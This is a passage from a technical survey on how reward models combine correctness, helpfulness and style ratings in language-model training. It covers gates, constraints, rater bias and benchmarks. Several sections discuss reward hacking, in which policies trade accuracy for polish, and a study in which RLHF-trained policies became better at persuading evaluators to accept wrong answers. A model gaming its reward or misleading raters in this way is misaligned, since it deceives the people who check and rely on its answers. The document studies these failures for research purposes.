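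An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. For every level of utility, the set of achievable states at or above that level must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a common reason for compactness, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less while the losses elsewhere continue. Ratings from 0 to 4 can't fall without limit, so the first theorem is more relevant to a correctness score.

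The theoretical model fits chatbot training only in part. Attributes do compete for length and for the distance a policy may move from its starting point under a KL penalty. But correctness and helpfulness often rise together, as when a policy fixes the boiling point in the pasta answer. The theorem also describes the extreme case in which nothing in the reward depends on correctness, whereas a scalar reward model partly reflects correctness because people mark answers down for errors they notice.

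Once the reward includes a correctness score, correctness is no longer an omitted attribute, so the theorem no longer implies that it must fall to its minimum, though it may still fall. For example, if a given amount of training effort can raise correctness by 1 point or helpfulness by 2, then with the HelpSteer2 weights, correctness would add 0.8 to the reward and helpfulness 1.3. A policy would gain more reward by becoming more helpful until further gains in helpfulness got harder. Training therefore favors the attribute with the highest weight relative to the effort needed to raise it.

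In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was much easier than answering correctly. When they cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers over the limit barely changed. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A developer who judges priorities by the weights alone could therefore be badly wrong about what training will produce.

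Including correctness also doesn't protect the attributes that the reward still omits. For example, the goodness score has no term for expressing suitable uncertainty, so a policy could stop doing that without its correctness score falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to prevent the optimizer from changing the omitted attributes, which a KL penalty does crudely. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. Under further assumptions, these revisions guarantee improvement, but only close to the state in which the person chose the proxy. For a reward model, this remedy would mean collecting new ratings as the policy's answers change.

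### True trades and false readings

The theorems assume that the proxy measures its attributes without error, but a correctness head can be wrong. Training can then reduce accuracy in two ways: the correctness score can fall while the total reward still rises, as in the example with a gain of 0.30, or the correctness score can rise while the answer becomes less accurate.

Suppose that the head adds $b$ points to an answer's true correctness $c$ for every point of polish $p$. The reward becomes

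$$w_c(c + b\,p) + w_p\,p = w_c\,c + (w_p + b\,w_c)\,p.$$

One point of polish is now worth $w_p/w_c + b$ points of real correctness. Raising the weight on correctness shrinks the first term but does not change $b$. In the earlier pasta example, a polish of 4 raised the wrong answer's correctness rating by 2 points, so $b$ was 0.5. Even if the developer gave polish no weight in the reward, two points of polish would still make up for one point of correctness.

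If a policy gives up correctness for style, developers can detect this by recording the average correctness score during training. If the score itself is wrong and rises as accuracy falls, developers need an independent check, such as questions with known answers. Researchers often use a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how real quality changes as a policy is optimized against an imperfect proxy.

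When the correctness score is wrong, developers can have experts check the facts before they rate an answer, or replace the correctness head with an exact test where one exists. They can also combine several reward models, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) did in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes. If all of them were trained on ratings from annotators who missed errors in assertive text, they will all give such text the same inflated rating.

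Even perfect scores would leave true trades profitable, because a drop of one point in correctness would still cost only 0.8. Preventing those trades requires a different way of combining the scores. Here are four rules applied to two invented answers, with correctness $c$ and polish $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Reward | A: $c$ = 0.7, $p$ = 0.7 | B: $c$ = 0.45, $p$ = 1 | B with $c$ overrated at 0.9 |
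|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $c + p$ | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.90 |
| Product | $c \times p$ | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | the lower of $c$ and $p$ | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Gate | $c + p$ if $c$ is at least 0.6, otherwise $c$ | 1.40 | 0.45 | 1.90 |

With accurate scores, only the sum ranks B above A. Once the correctness head overrates B, all four rules do.

### Products and minimums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a product from the goal that an answer should be good in every respect. They count an answer as good on an attribute if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer, and replace each raw score $r_i$ with the logarithm of that probability:

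$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so $u$ is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every attribute. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw Bradley–Terry scores gives a tie, because the second answer's very high score on one attribute makes up for its poor score on the other. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, so $u$ is higher for the balanced answer.

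This approach assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, judgements of each attribute are independent. In the team's tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, it improved results at every strength of KL penalty they tried. Independence is harder to defend for correctness and helpfulness, since a judge who spots an error will usually mark down both. Developers also have to choose a reference score. For helpfulness, the team used one that about 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed.

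Multiplying the two scores still lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. If correctness falls from 0.90 to 0.85 while polish rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the product rises from 0.81 to 0.84. The product rises whenever one score grows by a larger factor than the other shrinks, so if correctness is halved, polish has to more than double. If either score is zero, the product is zero regardless of the other score.

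Using the lowest attribute score as the reward protects correctness only when correctness is the lowest. If correctness is 0.9 and polish is 0.4, a policy can raise its reward by letting correctness fall to 0.5 while polish rises to 0.5. The rule also ignores improvements in every attribute except the lowest, and it requires comparable scales, so that a 0.6 for correctness is as bad as a 0.6 for polish.

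### Gates

A gate withholds the reward for other attributes unless correctness reaches a threshold $t$. When correctness is either 0 or 1, multiplying the reward by it also works as a gate. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, compare $0.7C + 0.3\ell$ with $C(0.7 + 0.3\ell)$, where $C$ is correctness and $\ell$ measures whether the reasoning is in the requested language. A wrong answer in the right language earns nothing under the product but 0.3 under the sum, and such answers accounted for a large share of the reward in their training run.

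Gates have a further advantage in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, work out the advantage for a reward $R + \lambda S$, where $R$ measures success at the task and $S$ rewards short answers. If every answer in the group is equally wrong, $R$ cancels out and the formula reduces to

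$$A = \frac{\lambda(S - \mu_S)}{\lambda\,\sigma_S} = \frac{S - \mu_S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The weight $\lambda$ cancels as well. On prompts that are too hard for the policy, an additive reward therefore trains style at full strength, however little weight the developer gave it. With a gate, every answer in the group gets zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

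The main drawback of a gate is also that the policy may learn nothing, which can happen when every sampled answer is wrong. If a policy answers a question correctly 2% of the time and GRPO samples 16 answers, all 16 will be wrong in about 72% of groups. *StructReward* (2026) gives a small reward of 0.10 for correct formatting even when the final answer is wrong, but it rewards good intermediate steps only when the final answer is right. When every answer is wrong, the only remaining signal is therefore about formatting.

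In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewarding short answers only when they were correct raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7% with the team's own version of GRPO. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy stayed at 93.9%. This condition protected correctness where it conflicted with brevity, but weakened control of length. The correctness signal came from comparing final answers with known solutions, so false readings were much less of a concern than they would be with a learned correctness head.

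A learned head also predicts a continuous rating. With a threshold of 3, answers rated 2.99 and 3.01 get very different rewards, although the difference between them may be noise. Li, Lou and colleagues found that hard gates failed with continuous rewards, so they multiplied the task reward by a length factor instead. The effect of length then grows smoothly with task success, which removes the sudden jump. But as with any product, a proportional gain in one factor can again offset a loss in the other.

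Gating can make correct answers less likely. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for correct answers no longer than the median correct answer, 0.5 for longer correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If a fraction $q$ of the group is correct, the average reward is about $0.75q$. Once more than two thirds of the answers are correct, this average exceeds 0.5, so every longer correct answer has a negative advantage and the policy becomes less likely to produce it. The proposed fix is to raise any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero.

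### Constraints with an adaptive multiplier

Instead of choosing a fixed weight for correctness, a developer can set a target $\theta$ for its average score and maximize the other attributes subject to that target:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{other}}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{corr}}] \ge \theta.$$

The standard method adds $\mu\,(\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{corr}}] - \theta)$ to the objective. The multiplier $\mu$ acts as the weight on correctness and changes during training:

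$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\theta - \bar r_{\text{corr}})\big).$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{corr}}$ is the average correctness score in the latest batch and $\eta$ is a step size. With a target of 3.5, an average of 3.2 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.03. It keeps rising until the policy reaches the target, so the developer doesn't have to guess how large it must be to outweigh an easier attribute. If the policy can't reach the target, the weight keeps growing and the other attributes stop mattering.

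At any one moment, the reward is still a weighted sum, which *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes with the multipliers as weights. Trading correctness for style on individual answers can therefore still raise the reward, as long as average correctness stays on target. Three answers rated 4 and one rated 0 satisfy a target of 3, even though one user in four gets a completely wrong answer.

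Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on average harmfulness, has the same weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace this limit with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the limit. This avoids adjusting a multiplier, but the limit still applies only to average harmfulness.

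Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints mainly to stop reward scores from rising too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely the wording of its reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, quality, measured by an average of other automatic metrics, improved at first and then declined. They called the reward values where the decline began proxy points. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

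They then compared three kinds of constraint, which required each score to be at least, at most, or exactly its proxy point. The minimum and equality versions both beat ordinary PPO, with equality slightly ahead by the end of training. The maximum version did worse, apparently because it was unstable. It maximized the same scores it was meant to limit, whereas the other two kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point. Setting the equality targets 10% too high or too low also reduced quality.

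Setting a minimum for the correctness score guards against training that gives up correctness for style, and setting an upper limit guards against scores that rise without the answers becoming more correct. Requiring the score to equal a target does both on average. The multiplier on that constraint can become negative, so that training lowers a correctness score that has risen past the point where it can be trusted.

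These methods are harder to run than a fixed sum. The theory guarantees only that the average of the policies and multipliers over training approaches a solution, so the final policy may not satisfy the constraints. The multipliers can also respond too slowly. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep them within fixed bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a language model as the reward model and found that this function kept the multipliers high for too long after the policy had met its target. Clipping them at the bounds worked better.

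Finding the proxy points took ten training runs and an outside measure of quality. A version that uses less compute searches for them during a single run but still requires that measure. An upper limit on a correctness score can therefore prevent false readings only if developers have another way to check whether the policy's answers are right.

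## Evidence from rating data: what human correctness scores measure

Random mistakes in the ratings largely average out over thousands of examples, but a correctness head reproduces any mistake that most raters make consistently, which limits how well its scores track accuracy.

### How people produced the ratings

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues hired about 200 people in the United States through Scale AI, a data annotation company. Candidates took an English test and a training course, which ended with a trial on 35 sample answers. A single rater scored each answer from 0 to 4 on all five attributes, without comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. Many prompts asked for a summary, a rewrite or a fact from a supplied text, so raters could often check an answer against the prompt itself.

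For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 raters, again all in the United States. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. These prompts were much shorter and seldom came with a reference text, so raters more often had to know the facts or look them up. Each rater scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that large differences in quality would show up in the scores. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it.

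Because the raters had no expertise in programming, the team filtered out prompts that contained snippets of popular programming languages and told raters to skip any remaining task that required more than trivial code. The guidelines have no such rule for medicine or law, where errors can be just as hard for a layperson to spot.

Raters could also mark how confident they were in a correctness rating, and were supposed to choose "not confident" if they couldn't verify key information. But the reward model learns only from the 0–4 ratings, so unless the team filtered out unsure ratings, a 4 from an unsure rater counts as much as a 4 from someone who checked.

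### Added detail can raise correctness

The HelpSteer2 guidelines call the attribute "Correctness/Completeness". A score of 4 means the answer contains nothing false and leaves out nothing necessary. A 3 means it contains nothing misleading but lacks a little information. The description of a 2 mentions a mix of true and false statements, as well as missing details.

If an answer is entirely true but omits a necessary step, adding the step can raise its rating from 3 to 4. This is reasonable, but it means a higher correctness score doesn't always indicate fewer errors. A rater who can't check the facts may also give a long answer credit for seeming thorough. Under the guidelines, raters also ticked separate boxes for incorrect information and for missing key information. These boxes could be used to distinguish errors from omissions, but the reward model doesn't predict them.

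In one example from the guidelines, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. "No" and a full sentence with the same meaning both get 4 for correctness, but the full sentence gets a lower rating for helpfulness. Under the guidelines, raters should also prefer an answer that says the model can't access the internet over one that contains made-up facts.

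### Why correctness and helpfulness almost coincide

In both datasets, correctness follows helpfulness far more closely than any other attribute does. These are the Pearson correlations with helpfulness, where 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
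| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The square of the correlation between two ratings is the share of the variance in one that a linear prediction from the other explains. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, and $0.943^2 \approx 0.889$, so helpfulness leaves about 11% of the variance in correctness unexplained. Some of that 11% is noise from raters who were careless or interpreted the scale differently. The rest is the information about correctness that a linear prediction from helpfulness would miss.

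The first dataset shows the same overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains $0.8525^2$, or 72.7%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity added only about 0.3 percentage points.

The 11% also limits how many answers in the data can be rated helpful but wrong. Correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27, so predicting them from helpfulness gives a root-mean-square error of about $1.27 \times \sqrt{0.111} \approx 0.42$ points. An answer rated 4 for helpfulness has a predicted correctness of about 4. If raters gave it 1 for correctness, the prediction would be off by three points. By Chebyshev's inequality, errors that large can occur for at most $(0.42/3)^2$, or 2%, of answers. A correctness head therefore has few examples of appealing but badly wrong answers to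 learn from, either because such answers were rare or because raters did not recognize them.

One explanation for the overlap is that the raters rated carefully, since an answer with a serious error is usually not much help. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important in HelpSteer2 because stronger models had made nearly every answer coherent, leaving factual quality as the main difference between them. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness also fell to 0.06, which supports this explanation because it suggests that raters were not simply rewarding length.

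The rise in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 is weaker support than it looks because correctness ratings varied more in HelpSteer2. A wider spread raises a correlation even if raters judge each answer as before. If the unexplained variance had stayed at its HelpSteer level, the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.91.

The other explanation is a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences every rating. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when they showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make an answer's statements false, and the instructions asked people to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. They also marked more self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt either. Their marks for repetition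 and refusal stayed about the same, so the impression did not affect every rating.

Hosking and colleagues also found that nearly every type of error correlated more strongly with overall scores from people who had just checked the answer for specific errors than with scores from people who had not. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer for helpfulness and correctness in the same task, which may explain some of the 0.94 correlation between the two ratings.

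Both explanations are probably partly right, and the correlation can't show how much each contributes. To separate them, researchers would have to change an answer's style while keeping its facts the same, or have different people rate the two attributes. The low correlation for verbosity doesn't rule out an effect of style, because verbosity is only one feature of it. HelpSteer2 has no ratings for confidence or formatting, so its ratings can't show whether these features raised correctness scores.

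The correctness ratings mostly duplicate the helpfulness ratings. They are sound if raters were diligent, but if a halo effect influenced raters, they also contain some of the stylistic appeal that developers wanted to keep out. In either case, most of the reward comes from two ratings that seldom differ, because the goodness score gives helpfulness and correctness about three quarters of its total weight.

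### Agreement among raters is not accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. The measure compares the squared differences between pairs of raters with the differences that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between raters}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Agreement rose at each stage of the project:

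| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of the improvement came from clarifying how the guidelines applied to awkward cases and having at least two people review each annotation. The rest came from discarding ratings. When an answer had more than three ratings, the team kept the three that agreed most. Scale AI also removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, about half of all annotations were excluded.

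Suppose three people rate the polished, wrong pasta answer for helpfulness. Two give it 4, and the third, who knows how altitude affects boiling, gives it 1. Because the scores differ by three points, two more people rate the answer, and both give it 4. The selection keeps the three ratings that agree most, all 4s, and drops the rating from the only person who noticed the error. If four people had noticed the error and one had missed it, the same procedure would have dropped the careless rating.

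Selection therefore makes ratings more accurate when most raters are right and less accurate when most are wrong. If each of five raters has an independent 80% chance of spotting an error, a majority will spot it 94% of the time. If the error is subtle and each rater has a 40% chance, a majority will spot it only 32% of the time. A separate correctness score is most needed for subtle errors in persuasive answers.

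The team removed answers based only on strong disagreement about helpfulness, but agreement on correctness rose by 0.078, compared with 0.012 for verbosity (last row of the table). Raters who strongly disagreed about whether an answer was helpful evidently tended to disagree about whether it was correct. Some of the removed answers may have impressed one rater while another noticed their flaws.

Removing noisy ratings is still useful, and Wang and colleagues found that agreement was crucial for training. But a high kappa shows only that raters could reproduce each other's scores. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a different agreement measure). In the second, a more careful check showed that crowdworkers had missed most of the errors.

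### How assertive wording changed the errors that raters found

For that second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added a hidden instruction to some prompts. One version told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers who had not seen the instructions checked 1,500 answers for errors, with directions to use Wikipedia or Google for factual claims. The researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, these were the percentages of answers marked as containing a factual error:

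| Wording | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers rated assertive answers the most accurate of the three kinds and cautious answers the least accurate. The researchers checked the answers and found the opposite order.

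The 300 checked answers were divided among five kinds of instruction, so each of the researchers' error rates is based on no more than about 15 errors. This is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But their results show no sign that errors became rarer as the tone grew more confident, while the error rate from the crowdworkers' ratings fell by more than two thirds.

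The crowdworkers also overlooked errors they could have found without outside knowledge. An answer counted as inconsistent if it misrepresented information in the request, such as the article it was supposed to summarize. Crowdworkers marked 2.6% of assertive answers as inconsistent, while the researchers marked 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Supplying a reference text, as many HelpSteer prompts did, therefore doesn't ensure that raters will closely compare the answer with it.

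Language complexity made a much smaller difference. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language.

HelpSteer2's raters were probably more careful than these crowdworkers. They had training and several rounds of review. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking two answers, and their median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Hosking and colleagues expected that trained raters and careful aggregation would reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues did not vary tone while keeping the facts the same, so the size of the effect in HelpSteer2 is unknown.

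### Wrong answers that training has made persuasive

A policy in training can produce answers that are harder to judge than those in a fixed dataset. Wen and colleagues found that their policy became better at defending wrong answers after training on chatbot votes. They asked evaluators directly whether an output was correct and paid a bonus for correct judgements.

Another experiment used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. In a programming task, the policy earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. They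 spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase was not due to less effort. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in how the reading policies were trained. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500 tokens each. By the paper's estimate, this removed the information needed to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the story. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models could not check it, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

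Chandna and colleagues then repeated the chatbot-vote experiment with a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

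Accuracy therefore improved mainly because of access to the full story. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Even so, their reading experiments are weak evidence that ordinary preference training makes policies misleading. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming policy or repeat the human evaluation.

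The approval rates are still evidence about human raters. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and only had to judge correctness, but in three minutes they accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument. Asking specifically about correctness was not enough to prevent these mistakes. The evaluators gave a single verdict on each output, and Wen and colleagues left open whether more detailed feedback would be more reliable.

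### Helping people check facts

If raters miss errors because checking takes time and knowledge, developers can help them check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. They let raters search the web and compared the raters' verdicts with labels from a separate group of high-quality raters.

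Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about five people raised this to 80.6%, so most of the mistakes remained. An AI system that searched the web and evaluated the results was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

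The researchers then tried several ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the system's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters where the system was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages helped where the system was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. With this help, the combined method reached 91.3%.

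The benefit did not last into a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice and individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the help to the raters' skill.

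These figures suggest that practice and better evidence can improve correctness ratings, and that adding raters of the same kind has a limited effect. The figures can't be applied directly to HelpSteer2, whose raters judged whole answers on a five-point scale and counted omissions as well as errors. An average HelpSteer2 answer was about 1,500 characters long, so raters had many sentences to check for each rating.

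### Attribute ratings from an AI judge

A language model can also produce the attribute ratings. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that they found such ratings from GPT-4 difficult to trust, especially when nobody had compared them with human judgements. They were also concerned that OpenAI's terms of use restricted training on its output.

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge when training a small policy and as the main evaluator of the finished policy. In training, the judge rated answers from 0 to 9 on the five HelpSteer2 attributes. One part of the reward was the average of the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings. The other part rewarded the policy for predicting all five of the judge's ratings of its own answer.

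Even before this training, the policy could predict the judge's ratings well above chance from a few examples, and training reduced its average error by 0.25 to 0.66 points. The improvement persisted when two other AI judges rated the answers, so the policy is less likely to have learned only GPT-5.4's preferences. But AI judges can make the same errors as one another, just as human raters can. If all of them overrate a confident mistake, a policy can predict their correctness ratings accurately without any better knowledge of the facts.

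On AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, the judge's average across the three quality ratings also barely rose, from 0.788 to 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet when the same judge, GPT-5.4, compared answers directly, it preferred the trained policy to the original 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The ratings may have been too coarse to show a real improvement, or the judge may have preferred the new answers for qualities that the three attributes don't cover. Zhang and colleagues used open-ended prompts without known answers, so neither measure shows whether the policy's answers became more accurate.

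## Evidence from tests of reward models: right but plain against wrong but polished

A correctness head trained on HelpSteer2 learns from few examples of the most important case, answers that are wrong but polished. Researchers test how well a reward model handles such answers by giving it a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt and checking which one scores higher.

### Attribute and scalar models on RewardBench

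RewardBench, the benchmark used to choose the HelpSteer2 weights, has tests of this kind in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety tests whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect solutions to maths and programming problems. The overall score is the average accuracy across the four categories.

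The best-matched comparison comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same answers. One predicted all five HelpSteer2 ratings, while the other, a scalar reward model, predicted only helpfulness.

| Version | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
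| Five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

Dropping correctness and the other three attributes did not lower the overall score. A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers did about as well, at 92.7, once its loss gave more weight to strong preferences. A correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness ratings would explain these results, because the extra ratings would add little. Wang and colleagues note that a single rating is also simpler to use, since attributes can't conflict and nobody has to choose weights.

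The five-attribute version did lead by 1.3 points on Chat-Hard, the category closest to the problem of polished mistakes. Some of Chat-Hard's pairs come from LLMBar, where the worse answer may be well written but contain a flaw or answer a slightly different request. The lead is too small to rely on because the team reports only one score for each version. GPT-4 also labeled part of Chat-Hard, so the category partly measures agreement with that model.

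ArmoRM's result looks much more favorable to attribute-based scoring. On a version of RewardBench that also includes older preference data at half weight, it scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, the scalar model that supplied its frozen backbone. ArmoRM was slightly worse on Chat (96.9 against 99.4) but far better on Chat-Hard (76.8 against 65.1) and Reasoning (97.3 against 86.4).

Because the backbone was frozen, both models used the same hidden states. Those states therefore already contained the information behind the extra 5.4 points, but FsfairX's single output layer did not use it. ArmoRM also had ratings from eight more datasets, a correction for verbosity, and a gate trained on about a million comparisons, many of them between right and wrong steps in maths solutions. Those maths comparisons alone might explain much of the gain in Reasoning. A fairer test would have been to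 train a new scalar head on the same data, but Wang and colleagues, who developed ArmoRM, report no such model.

Even a perfectly matched comparison on RewardBench would not show whether a reward model prefers a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that the better answer in each RewardBench pair typically comes from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong models also tend to present their answers better, so a reward model can often choose correctly by judging presentation. A higher score doesn't guarantee a better policy either, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

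### How RM-Bench varies style and correctness separately

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench so that writing quality would not reveal which answer was right. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong. For chat prompts, the team had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and human annotators checked that the original was right and the altered version was wrong. For maths and code, the team sampled several answers to each problem and used known solutions or software tests to find one right answer and one wrong one. The safety prompts are either harmful, so the right answer is a refusal, or harmless but alarming ("How to kill an enemy in a video game?"), so the right answer helps.

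Every answer then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarize that to make a concise one. In chat, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed plain style and 423 with Markdown. The lengths differ less in code, where the averages are 503, 628 and 664.

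One of the chat prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The right answers explain that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong ones say that it illustrates quantum entanglement. Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels of difficulty:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
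|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, matches it in style in the normal ones, and is less elaborate in the hard ones. Suppose that being right adds $c$ points to an answer's reward and being more elaborate adds $s$. The right answer then leads by $c+s$ in an easy comparison, by $c$ in a normal one and by $c-s$ in a hard one. The wrong answer wins a hard comparison if $s$ is larger than $c$ for that pair.

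A reward model that scored responses only on how elaborate their presentation was would get 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. One that scored them only on correctness, and detected every error, would get 100% on all three. Accuracy on normal comparisons therefore measures how well a reward model detects errors, and the drop from easy to hard shows how much style affects its choices.

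RM-Bench seems to predict the quality of trained policies better than RewardBench does, though the evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues compared four scalar reward models with the policies trained on them. The correlation between benchmark scores and the policies' results in maths, code and safety was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

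### Attribute models lost less to style

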